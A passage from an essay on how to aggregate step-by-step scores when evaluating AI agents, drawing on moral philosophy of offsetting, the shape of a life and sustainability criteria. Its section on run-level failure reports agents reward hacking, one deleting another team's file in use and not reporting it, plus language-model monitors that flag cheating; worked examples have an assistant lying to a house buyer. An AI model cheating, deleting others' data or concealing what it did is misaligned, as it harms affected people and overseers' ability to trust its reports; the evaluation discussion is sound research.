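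Moral theories disagree about whether good actions can offset wrong ones, and their differences partly match those between the aggregation rules. One form of satisficing consequentialism requires a person's actions over a lifetime to do enough good in total, which works like a cut-off on a sum and allows offsetting. Another form requires each action to do enough good by itself, which is a threshold rule and excludes offsetting. Kantian ethics has a strict duty not to lie, which nothing offsets, and a looser duty to help others, under which someone who has helped Gail may be free not to help Ben. A Kantian could therefore want to score an assistant's honesty with a threshold and its helpfulness with a total.

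Foerster thinks blame can be offset even if wrongness can't. On this view, giving a kidney to a stranger, at least partly out of concern for the stranger, would earn enough praise to outweigh the blame for eating meat. If that's right, a run like B might be unacceptable even though the assistant's overall record is good.

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask whether an agent can make a risky act permissible by also reducing risk, and answer "sometimes Yes, sometimes No". Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out their main cases. A man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer downstream. If he also runs a machine that removes 100 units from the river, nobody is at greater risk and he does nothing wrong. But if the people downstream had already hired him to remove those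 100 units, removing them does not count as offsetting the trip, because he owed it to them already.

The second case suggests that the four candid messages in trajectory B don't make up for the lie in the fifth, because the assistant owed the buyer those messages whether or not it lied. A prompt retraction resembles the first case. If the assistant lies about the roof but corrects itself before the buyer relies on the lie, the buyer ends up about as well informed as if the assistant had told the truth.

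In Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, a boater pollutes one river and cleans another. Barry and Cullity doubt that he can justify the added risk to people on the first river by pointing to the benefit for people on the second. Likewise, an assistant can't make up for lying to one buyer by being unusually frank with the next. Barry and Cullity also deny credit to a boater who pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel an equally toxic trip. Berkey finds this too strict when the boater could have run a cleaning machine for the same price. The people downstream would have had to accept the boat trip with the machine running, and they are no worse off if Ned stays home instead.

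Barry and Cullity argue that cleaning the same river works because it leaves everyone's prospects unchanged. Someone who shakes a bag of lottery balls may change who loses, but does not make anyone more likely to lose. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson reply with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air above a crowd and, before the bullets land, throws in her bulletproof vest for someone to pick up. Each person's chance of dying returns to what it was before she fired, but she has still acted wrongly. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, defends carbon offsets even though they probably move harm from some people to others.

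John and colleagues also prove that certain plausible claims about offsets that benefit people other than the victims can't all be true. Suppose such an offset can excuse at least one wrong, and whenever one wrong can be excused this way, so can a very slightly worse one. If wrongs form a smooth scale from trivial to terrible, small steps lead from a minor wrong to arson and murder, and a large enough donation would excuse those too.

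The proof concerns permissibility, but the options it leaves resemble the options for aggregating scores. Averaging means accepting that enough good steps can outweigh anything, while using the minimum means denying that any step makes up for another, much as John and colleagues reject all such offsets. With a threshold of 0.6, high scores elsewhere can outweigh a message at 0.61 but not one at 0.59. John and colleagues find such sharp lines implausible because nothing important changes at that point.

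The threshold is vulnerable to this objection as a theory of value, but it is easier to defend as a practical standard. Spanish rules set a minimum of 100 litres of water per person per day, and a water authority can use that number without believing that 99 litres is a different kind of wrong. Retraction is the harder problem for both the threshold and the worst-step minimum. Under both, a lie that the assistant corrects a minute later scores the same as one it never corrects, while under the average, even candid messages unrelated to the lie raise the score. When the assistant quickly corrects a lie, an evaluator can avoid both mistakes by scoring the lie and the correction as a single step.

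### One step decides everything

The minimum depends only on the worst step, so trajectory B and a run of five lies both score 0. Defenders of the view can adopt *leximin*, which compares the worst steps first, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. Trajectory B then ranks above the five lies, because its second-worst message scores 0.9 and the second-worst lie scores 0. B and C still tie, because leximin doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

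Unlike the minimum, leximin satisfies separability for runs of equal length. If two runs share a step, changing that step's score in both never affects which run is better. Leximin does violate continuity, another condition of Debreu's theorem. A run with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 ranks above one with 0.5 and 0.6, but if the first run's 0.5 drops to 0.499, it ranks below the second despite its much higher score on the other step.

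Like the minimum, leximin doesn't let good steps make up for a lower worst score. It ranks five messages that each score 0.1 above trajectory B, which has four candid messages and one lie, even though a buyer would surely learn more from B. People who find that ranking too harsh can use an ordered weighted average, which gives the worst steps extra weight but still lets better steps offset them.

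A related objection is that an agent that cared only about its minimum would have no reason to behave well after a grave fault. After the opening lie in trajectory C, the assistant could tell four more without lowering the minimum, and a full confession would not raise it. This is also a problem for anyone who trains agents on the minimum.

Leximin also avoids this problem, because the remaining messages still affect the second-worst score and those above it. So does counting violations, as in the water experiment, because each further step below the threshold adds one. Under both methods, a confession counts only as one more good step and doesn't make the original lie less serious. A defender of the worst-step view may think it deserves no more credit than that.

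### Noisy scores and long runs

Suppose an assistant writes messages that all deserve an honesty score of 0.8, but the scorer makes independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected average score is 0.8 for a run of any length, but the expected minimum falls as the run gets longer, because the scorer has more chances to score a message far too low.

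| Messages | Expected average | Expected minimum | Chance that some score is below 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.684 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.575 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.549 | 90% |

If a run fails whenever its lowest score is below 0.6, scoring noise would make an assistant whose messages all deserve 0.8 fail nine out of ten runs of a hundred messages. Noise can also rank a worse run above a better one. Five messages that each deserve 0.7 have an expected minimum score of 0.584, while fifty messages that each deserve 0.8 have an expected minimum of 0.575.

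An evaluator can halve the standard deviation of the error, to 0.05, by scoring every message four times and averaging the results. This lowers the chance that the run of a hundred messages fails from 90% to about 0.3%. Averaging works this well only if the four errors are independent. A scorer that misreads a certain kind of polite refusal as evasion will probably misread it all four times. Evaluators can also compare only runs of similar length, or set the threshold to allow for the lowest score falling as runs get longer.

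Better scoring would not remove the whole effect of length. An assistant with a 1% chance of lying in each message has a 63% chance of lying at least once in a hundred messages. When it does lie, the run's minimum score is lower because the assistant did something worse, and defenders of the worst-step view want the score to reflect that.

### Counting a run as failed if the agent ever cheats

Tests that report the share of runs with at least one violation, like the one by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, use a worst-step rule with only two scores, pass and fail. The AI security company Gray Swan applies this rule to *reward hacking*, where an agent takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI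 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments and the company repeats each variant five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A rule that added up the space each step freed could have given that run a high score.

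The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same test to its cybersecurity evaluations. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model monitor reads each trajectory, labels both individual actions and the whole trajectory, and identifies whether the agent cheated at any point. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which matter a great deal when one flagged action is enough to flag the whole run. If a monitor wrongly flags one innocent action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of innocent runs that contain a hundred actions. The monitor can also miss cheating, so AISI treats its figures as a lower bound.

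Whether or not good steps can make up for bad ones, a small cheat is worth counting because it may be a sign that the model would behave worse when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) makes this point in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is a good reason to record every cheat, but it supports a conclusion about the model, and the run itself could still have done more good than harm.

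A yes-or-no score also hides how bad the worst step was. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, meaning no real damage, and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A yes-or-no score would treat an incident from either group as one failed run. Scoring each step on a graded scale and taking the minimum would separate them, though the evaluator would then need to decide how severe each violation is.

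## The view that the order of the steps matters, and the argument from the shape of a life

Trajectories B and C contain the same five messages, so every symmetric rule gives them the same score. In C the lie comes first, and anyone who prefers C because the assistant's honesty improved needs a rule that is sensitive to order. The main arguments for such rules come from the philosophy of well-being, which studies how the goodness of a person's whole life depends on how well it goes at each moment.

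Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* describes two camps. *Atomists* hold that well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a lifetime and depends only on what is going on at that moment. They also hold that order makes no difference when we combine the moments. *Holists* reject at least one of these claims.

### Two lives with the same sum

The best-known case for holism comes from Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*. He imagines two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then climbs through setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through disasters into a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still say the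 life that improves is better. He needs to claim only that this preference is reasonable, not that it is correct, because an additive theory of well-being rules it out from the start.

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) quotes a numerical version of the argument from Temkin. One life has five twenty-year segments at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same segments in reverse order. Both total 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, the simple sum would rank it above the improving one.

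The idea is much older than this debate. Raibley reports that Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, defended a principle he called *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. On this principle, a process that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to good, which is better than one that goes from good to bad. The first comparison is hard to believe unless both processes have the same total value, since otherwise a bad start would count as better than a good one with no compensating benefit.

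Velleman also objects to what an additive theory implies about beginnings. Each happy year would raise the lowest total value a life could have, and each unhappy year would lower the highest. Yet nobody reading the opening chapters of a biography thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". Velleman accepts that a bad start can permanently damage a life, but he denies that it has to. The same arithmetic applies to a run of five messages, each scored from 0 to 1. An opening lie scored 0 limits the sum to 4, and four opening messages at 0.9 guarantee at least 3.6.

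### Timing or meaning

Velleman developed his view partly in reply to Michael Slote, who had compared two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, wins high office late and dies in office. The other reaches the same office young and achieves as much, but loses the office and never regains it. Slote thought we would naturally consider the first man more fortunate, and concluded that what happens late in life counts for more.

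To test this, Velleman imagines offering one of the politicians ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, before he knows anything about his life. Velleman expects him to be indifferent, and to form a preference only when he learns that the late success would complete a long climb and the early success would precede a fall. On Velleman's view, timing matters only because it affects what an event means in the story of a life. An election victory after years of struggle rewards the struggle, while a lottery win that lets the politician retire makes it pointless, even if it leaves him just as well off from day to day.

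Velleman compares two lives in which you are equally well off at every moment. In one, you spend ten unhappy years in a marriage, divorce, and immediately marry someone else happily. In the other, the first marriage becomes happy after ten equally unhappy years, and you come to see those years as its foundation. Velleman thinks the second life is better because the later happiness redeems the bad years, which are wasted in the first life.

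He makes a similar point about learning from misfortune. If only the sum mattered, someone urged to learn from a personal tragedy could reasonably say that they would rather read a book that taught them something equally valuable.

This goes further than saying that order matters. The marriages have the same levels of well-being in the same order, so any function of those levels must give them the same value. Velleman concludes that no algorithm applied to amounts of momentary well-being can give the value of a life, even one that accounts for their order. Other holists think the value of improvement can be explained more simply, and their explanations are easier to turn into rules.

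### Rules that weight steps by position

Slote's idea can be written as a weighted sum in which later steps have larger weights, like the rising weights applied earlier to the four trajectories. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, reads Slote slightly differently, as giving the most weight to the prime of life and less to childhood and old age. On this reading, the weights for five messages might be 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. B and C then tie at 0.80, because the first and last messages count equally.

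Both versions are additive rules, since the weight of a step depends on its position and not on the other scores. An additive rule can therefore be sensitive to order. Velleman objects to weights because, however little childhood counts, enough childhood happiness could still make up for a disastrous middle age.

Joshua Glasgow, whose account Fletcher also sets out, thinks that losing well-being is bad in itself, over and above the badness of the lower level, and that gaining it is good in itself. To express this as a rule for scores x₁, …, xₙ, we can add k times all the changes to the sum:

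x₁ + … + xₙ + k[(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)].

The number k sets the weight of the changes between steps. Every score except the first and last appears in the brackets once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bracket reduces to xₙ − x₁. With k = 0.5, C scores 3.60 + 0.45 = 4.05 and B scores 3.60 − 0.45 = 3.15. A and D end where they began, so their scores equal their sums, 3.25 and 4.00.

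This is also a weighted sum. The first step has weight 1 − k, the last has weight 1 + k, and all the others have weight 1. If gains and losses count equally, the steps in between affect the score only through the ordinary sum.

Weighting losses more heavily than gains changes this. Take two runs of four messages, one scoring 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and the other 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9. With k = 0.5 for all changes, both score 3.0. If k stays at 0.5 for gains but rises to 1 for losses, the fluctuating run drops to 2.8 and the steady one stays at 3.0. This rule would fit the preference for a steady rise that Sierra and colleagues mention. It is not separable, because whether a middle score produces a loss depends on its neighbours.

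Fletcher instead proposes *End of Life*, the view that how well someone is doing at the end contributes more to their lifetime well-being than how well they are doing at any other point. This view doesn't compare the end with the beginning. To score a trajectory this way, we might count the last step one and a half times and every other step once.

| Explanation | Weights on five messages | A | B | C | D |
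| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later goods count more | 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15, 5/15 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| The prime counts more | 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gains are good, losses bad | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| The end counts more | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 3.58 | 3.60 | 4.05 | 4.25 |

The weights add up to one only in the top two rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. The weights for the eight messages of D follow the same patterns. The bottom two rules differ only in the weight of the first step, and Fletcher's main argument is about that weight.

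Fletcher imagines a parent who moves from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that a child's early years will be slightly worse and the child's life will slope upward. In another case, someone leaves parties early and reads duller books in the first half of life for the same purpose. If an upward slope were valuable, there would be some reason to do these things, but Fletcher sees none. Counting the end of a life more heavily gives no such reason, because making the beginning worse doesn't improve the end.

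Glasgow replies, in a passage Fletcher quotes, that the value of the slope may always be smaller than the difference in well-being between the first and last moments, which means that k is less than one in the formula. Lowering the first score by 0.1 then lowers the sum by 0.1 and raises the slope's value by only 0.1 × k. Fletcher calls this kind of reply ad hoc, and finds it a suspicious coincidence that any loss of well-being should outweigh the slope it produces. But setting k below one is enough to guarantee this, and the slope can still outweigh well-being in other cases, as when C beats D even though D's sum is 0.40 higher. The formula can't remove the outweighed reason to worsen the start, however. With k = 0.5, worsening the start by 0.1 still adds 0.05 through the slope, and Fletcher thinks it should add nothing.

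Fletcher supports his own view with a choice between two vets. One gives a dog a painful vaccination in the middle of its life and a painless death at the end. The other gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks the owner has some reason to choose the first vet, even if the dog forgets the vaccination at once. He also argues that the very short life of a child with a life-limiting condition seems better if it improves than if it declines, although it is too short to include a prime or a long struggle that pays off.

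He accepts an awkward consequence of his view, that it can be better for a life to end at a high point than to continue at a lower but still positive level. The corresponding rule penalises some harmless additions to a trajectory. For example, after C's last message at 0.9, a sixth message scoring x changes the total by 1.5x − 0.45, so any score below 0.3 lowers the total.

### Relations between efforts and results

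Dorsey and Kauppinen agree with Velleman that improvement matters because of what connects the events. Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson, who went from sporting fame to prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated coaching career. Dorsey thinks her life has something good that Simpson's lacks, but he takes the upward slope to be only a sign that someone's efforts and achievements fit together in valuable ways.

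To separate the slope from those relations, Dorsey imagines two people who spend their lives connected to a machine that produces pleasure. Twice a year, the machine raises one person's pleasure and lowers the other's, and both lives contain the same total pleasure. Dorsey finds it implausible that the order could matter here. Fletcher replies that lives containing only pleasure are too strange to be a good guide, and that even on such a machine, ending in pain seems worse than starting in pain.

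Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, proposes a formula for what makes one life story better than another for the person living it:

value of an event = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which success is deserved.

The contribution can be negative, and it includes help toward goals the person adopts later. A person deserves success to the extent that they achieve it by using their own abilities. The value of a period is the sum over its events. Kauppinen offers this as a heuristic because he has no procedure for assigning the numbers.

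Suppose, with invented numbers, that a painful year of counselling feels the same in both marriages. In the first, it contributes 0.5 to a happy marriage worth 10, and the couple deserve their success to degree 0.8, so the year is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. In the second, the couple divorce and the counselling helps with nothing afterwards, so its contribution is 0 and the year is worth 0.

The formula also explains why earning a reward is better than receiving a windfall. Kauppinen borrows an example of two writers who gain the same self-esteem and fame, one by finishing a novel and the other by winning the lottery. Even if both aimed at self-esteem and fame all along, the novelist deserves them more.

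Glasgow tries to isolate improvement by comparing two years in which luck decides everything. In one, you start out lonely and unemployed and end up in love and happily employed. In the other, the reverse happens. Kauppinen answers that we prefer the first year because we assume the person wanted love and work throughout, which makes one year a story of success and the other a story of failure. He also reports a case from Elizabeth Harman that is harder for him to explain. One gay man lives through a change from social exclusion to acceptance, another lives through the opposite change, and neither helped bring it about. Kauppinen shares the preference for the first life and tentatively suggests that people who identify with a group may share in its success. That explanation seems strained, and Harman's case is better evidence for Glasgow's view than Glasgow's own example.

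Kauppinen adds up the values of events, but on his view the value of an event can depend on what happens years later. Velleman rejects this. He argues that later success can change what a bad year contributes to a life, but not how bad the year was at the time. Dorsey agrees with Kauppinen on this point and argues that the significance of a life's shape is compatible with adding up values, though other philosophers dispute that compatibility. A practical drawback of Kauppinen's approach for scoring an agent's work is that a step's score remains provisional until the run is over, and sometimes after that.

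### The case for adding up after all

Fred Feldman defends a hedonist theory on which the value of a life is the sum of its pleasures minus its pains. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* (2024), by Hersch and Weltman, describes his dilemma for people who think the shape of a life affects its value. If the people in the examples notice how their lives are going, the one whose life improves gets extra pleasure from it, so the sums are not equal. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the shape could make their lives better or worse. According to Kauppinen, Feldman also suspects that we confuse a more beautiful life with one that is better for the person living it.

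Dorsey responds by stipulating that Simpson cares about being in prison but not about having once been better off. Dorsey still thinks Nospmis has something Simpson lacks. Velleman, answering a similar charge, says that people asked to explain their preference would mention the improvement itself, and would not claim that the joys of old age are greater than those of youth. This shows what people think they are judging, but not that they have managed to hold the sums equal in their heads, which Feldman doubts.

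Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, extend the additive view beyond pleasure. They divide well-being at a moment into three parts: whatever the person enjoys at that moment taken alone, a retrospective part that depends on how the present looks in light of the past, and an expectational part that depends on what the person expects or could reasonably expect. They then add up well-being across moments.

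In their example, Val wins an acting award after twenty-five years of obscurity. The award is worth more because of those years, but the extra value belongs to the moment of winning and the moments after it. The years of obscurity stay as bad as they were. If a hard beginning makes later success more valuable, then an improving life has a larger sum than its mirror image. Two curves with opposite slopes and the same area would then not accurately describe the two lives.

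Hersch and Weltman hold that the future affects well-being only through expectations. Suppose an athlete trains hard and then loses the championship through bad luck. Kauppinen's formula makes the training worth less because of the loss. Hersch and Weltman say the training was worth what the athlete could expect from it, just as a sensible investment doesn't become a mistake when it happens to fail. They admit that this leaves out part of the intuition. If a fluke prevents anyone from finishing a dead scientist's project, Hersch and Weltman have to say that the fluke makes no difference to how good the scientist's life was.

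Their later paper argues that people who prefer the upward slope are responding to something other than the slope itself. Forwards Button ages normally and has 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being in successive stages of life. Backwards Button ages in reverse and has the same stages in the opposite order. Each life totals 52. At any point, it would make sense for Backwards Button to want Forwards Button's future. If he could switch after two stages, his total would be 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80. He would be right to want this because it gives him more well-being. People also like to have bad things behind them, and that preference favours the upward slope at every moment.

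Hersch and Weltman object to Glasgow that missing out on a good thing can be as regrettable as losing it. Forwards Button never had in his youth the good things that Backwards Button starts with and loses. They also imagine a genie who offers to turn five past years of suffering into happy ones. It would be strange to refuse in order to protect the upward slope of one's life. The argument is less damaging than it looks, because the gain-and-loss formula with k below one also recommends accepting the offer. But it does show that slope can't matter more than well-being itself.

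Hersch and Weltman explain well why someone in the middle of a life would want it to improve. They say less about why people prefer the improving life when they compare two finished lives from outside. The additive view can accommodate that preference by using the retrospective part of well-being, but then scoring a moment requires knowing what came before it. Unlike on Kauppinen's view, the score still doesn't depend on what comes after, which is useful for a monitor that has to judge unfinished runs.

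### From lives to conduct

These arguments concern how good a life is for the person living it. Velleman says in a note that he isn't discussing whether a life is morally praiseworthy. Alignment concerns how an agent treats other people. None of these philosophers applies their account of lifetime well-being to that question, so the conclusions that follow extend their arguments.

Velleman thinks that what is good for a creature depends on what it can care about. A cow can't care about its life as a whole, so he concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything. But an honesty score doesn't measure what is good for the assistant. In the house sale, the buyer's interests are the ones that matter, so anyone who argues that the score should depend on the order of the steps has to show that the order matters to the buyer or to what the assistant owes the buyer.

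Improvement by itself fails this test. Suppose the assistant sends the five messages to five different buyers and lies to only one of them. Whether the lie comes first or last makes no difference to any of the buyers. Glasgow's gains and losses are good or bad for someone who lives through them, and nobody in this example does. A rising score may be evidence that the assistant will behave well next time, but it doesn't make the lie any less serious for the buyer who received it.

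Slote's weights don't apply to a run of messages either, since it has no childhood or prime. A late message may matter more because the buyer is about to sign the contract, but then the extra weight should go to what the assistant says before the signing, wherever that falls in the run. Fletcher's emphasis on the end has a similar limit, because the last step of an agent's run is often a routine acknowledgement. Endings deserve extra attention when they leave a harm that nobody will have another chance to prevent, as when the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file and finished without reporting it.

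The idea that later good can redeem a misfortune is more tempting to transfer from lives to conduct, and more dangerous. If I learn from a misfortune, I am the one who benefits. But if an assistant lies to a buyer about a leaking roof and its developers use the incident to train a more honest model, the buyer still has a leaking roof. Kauppinen's formula would have the same problem if we applied it directly to conduct, because it would give a positive score to a lie that contributed to a valuable goal. His measure of desert has no obvious place here either, since the assistant's hard work in finding a true answer doesn't make the answer worth more to the buyer.

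Velleman's argument about beginnings partly applies to sequences of actions. It seems wrong for four candid messages to guarantee a good score whatever the assistant says next, and the buyer in trajectory B already had this complaint. It seems much less wrong for an opening lie to limit how good the run can be. A serious wrong can reasonably count against an agent's record, at least until the agent puts it right, though we may not want an unhappy childhood to count permanently against a life.

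Velleman's point about meaning applies to conduct most clearly in cases of repair. In one version of trajectory C, the second message admits that the roof has leaked and encloses the repair bills. In another, the second message candidly answers a question about the boiler, and nobody mentions the roof again. Both versions score 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, so every rule based on the ordered scores ties them, just as it ties the two marriages. The gain-and-loss formula, for example, gives both 4.05. But only the first buyer learns the truth about the roof. Order matters here because a correction has to follow the lie it corrects, but the evaluator also has to know what the later message was about.

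Promises have the same structure. If the assistant promises in its first message to send the survey and sends it in the fourth, it has kept its word. If it sends the survey first and then promises to send it, the promise is empty or confusing. Both cases contain the same two actions, but the relation between them differs. This relation resembles the link between effort and success in Kauppinen's account, except that the assistant owes the later step to someone else.

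An evaluator could represent such relations by adding a term for linked pairs of steps:

x₁ + … + xₙ + the sum of rᵢⱼ over all pairs with i before j,

where rᵢⱼ is positive if step j repairs a wrong done at step i, negative if it breaks a promise made there, and zero if the steps are unrelated. If correcting the lie about the roof is worth 0.5, the first version of C scores 4.10 and the second stays at 3.60. The credit for a repair must be smaller than the damage the lie did to the score. If a candid first message would have scored 0.9, a credit above 0.9 would give the assistant a higher total for lying and confessing than for telling the truth. This is the same restriction that Glasgow needs to avoid rewarding a bad start. Kept promises should add nothing, or the assistant could raise its score by making promises nobody needed.

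Whether later events can change the value of earlier ones also affects how to score a broken promise. Suppose the assistant promises the survey in good faith, and the surveyor's office then burns down with the only copy. Kauppinen's approach would lower the value of the promise because of the fire. Hersch and Weltman's approach is better for scoring honesty, since it treats the promise as honest if the assistant had good reason to expect to keep it. If the assistant could have sent the survey and chose not to, the deduction belongs to that later step. Failing to tell the buyer about the fire would be a further fault, scored separately.

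## The view that no stage may be sacrificed, and the criteria of sustainability

The correspondence about the house ends after a few messages, but an agent that manages a town's water supply has no last step. It can score well for years by pumping an aquifer faster than rain refills it, because those scores don't reflect the depletion. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a country's growth is sustainable. Many of them hold that no stage may be sacrificed to the others, so people today shouldn't use up what people will need later, or be made miserable for the sake of future gains.

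A criterion of sustainability ranks possible futures, each represented as an endless *stream* x₁, x₂, x₃, …, with one number for the well-being of each generation. This doesn't require believing that humanity will last forever. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) assumes an endless world so that planners don't have to base decisions on an unknown end date. Someone scoring an agent with no set end date can treat its steps as a stream for the same reason.

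### Impartiality and the Pareto condition

Two conditions seem hard to give up. Under *impartiality* between times, which economists call anonymity, exchanging the scores of two periods leaves a stream equally good. Under the *Pareto condition*, raising one period's score without lowering any other makes a stream better. For five messages, the plain sum satisfies both. For endless streams, the sum usually fails, because a stream of 1s and a stream of 0.5s both have infinite totals.

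No other formula satisfies both conditions. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) began a line of results showing this for continuous functions. According to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that it also holds without continuity.

One proof uses only the scores 0 and 1. It lists all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assigns one to each period. For every real number p between 0 and 1, the stream x(p) scores 1 in the periods whose fraction is below p and 0 in the rest. The stream y(p) is the same, except that one of the 0s is raised to 1. y(p) is better by the Pareto condition, so any scoring function W leaves a gap between W(x(p)) and W(y(p)).

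For any larger number q, the stream x(q) has a 1 wherever x(p) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and q. If the extra 1 in y(p) falls in a period where x(q) has a 0, impartiality lets us move it to a period where x(q) has a 1 and x(p) does not. Then x(q) is at least as high as y(p) in every period and higher in some, so x(q) is better. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p.

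So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W can't exist.

A stronger form of impartiality, which allows rearranging infinitely many periods at once, conflicts with even the mildest Pareto condition, that a stream with a higher score in every period is better. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, give two streams that show this:

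1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …

1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …

The upper stream is higher in every period, yet both streams contain the same numbers. Zuber and Asheim add that complete rankings satisfying ordinary impartiality and the full Pareto condition exist, but nobody can describe one explicitly. So a designer couldn't program one into an evaluator.

Coarser scores help only if we also accept a weaker Pareto condition. If scores are positive whole numbers, the minimum is impartial and rises whenever every period improves. If scores can take every value from 0 to 1, no function has both properties. Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra proved in 2011 that such a function exists exactly when the scale contains no subset ordered like the integers, negative and positive. Any scale with finitely many grades meets this condition. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*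 (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) proves that the same condition applies if the function must also rise when all but finitely many periods improve and none gets worse. For positive whole numbers, the paper's function compares how many periods have the lowest score, then how many have the second-lowest, and so on, much like leximin, but it ignores every score above the lowest one that occurs infinitely often.

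### An agent that uses up the aquifer

Suppose the water agent can choose between two policies, which produce streams X and Y. Stream X scores 1 in each of the first ten periods, while the agent drains the aquifer, and 0 in every period after that. Stream Y scores 0.6 in every period, because the agent pumps only what the rain replaces.

The usual criterion is the discounted sum, which gives up impartiality. We multiply it by 1 − β so that a constant stream gets its own level as its score:

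(1 − β)(x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …).

With β = 0.9, X scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 and Y scores 0.60, so draining the aquifer scores higher. Smaller discounts have the same effect over longer times. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) notes that discounting by 1% per period leaves about 37% of the value after a hundred periods. At 5% a year, a loss two hundred years away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the same loss today.

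Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects that discounting is a *dictatorship of the present*. A criterion is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some period after which nothing that happens in either stream could reverse the ranking. For X and Y, that point comes after twenty periods. Even if Y rose to 1 in the twenty-first period and stayed there forever, it would score 0.649, still below X's 0.651.

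The long-run average has the opposite problem. It is the limit of the average score over the first n periods as n grows, so no finite number of periods can affect it. Chichilnisky calls such a criterion a *dictatorship of the future*. It ranks Y above X, but it also gives the top score to a stream Z, in which the agent shuts off the water for ten periods to refill the aquifer and then scores 1 forever. Z would get the same score if the shutdown lasted a thousand periods. The average can also fail to converge, which leaves some streams unranked.

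Chichilnisky requires a complete ranking that improves whenever any generation does better and is a dictatorship of neither kind. Her solution adds the two kinds together:

W(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + … + φ(x).

The weights λ are positive and have a finite total, and φ depends only on the far future. If a stream settles at some level, φ is a fixed multiple of that level. For streams that never settle, she relies on a theorem that guarantees a suitable φ exists but doesn't specify which one. She also proves that every continuous criterion meeting her conditions has this form, provided trade-offs between generations don't depend on how well off they are.

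With equal weights on the discounted sum and the far-future level, X scores 0.33 and Y scores 0.60. Any far-future weight above about 8% is enough to move Y ahead of X. But with equal weights, Z scores 0.67 and beats both. Chichilnisky's criterion prevents the ranking from depending only on the near term or only on the far future, but it doesn't protect every stage from being sacrificed.

### Protecting the worst-off periods

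Maximin, the worst-step rule for streams, does protect them. If a stream has no lowest score, maximin uses the level that the scores approach from above. The economist Robert Solow applied maximin to generations in 1974, although John Rawls, the philosopher known for the principle, had not used it for saving between generations. X and Z both score 0 under maximin, and Y scores 0.60.

Zuber and Asheim's *rank-discounted* criterion is less extreme. It discounts periods by how well off they are, not by when they occur:

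(1 − β)(u(x₍₁₎) + βu(x₍₂₎) + β²u(x₍₃₎) + …),

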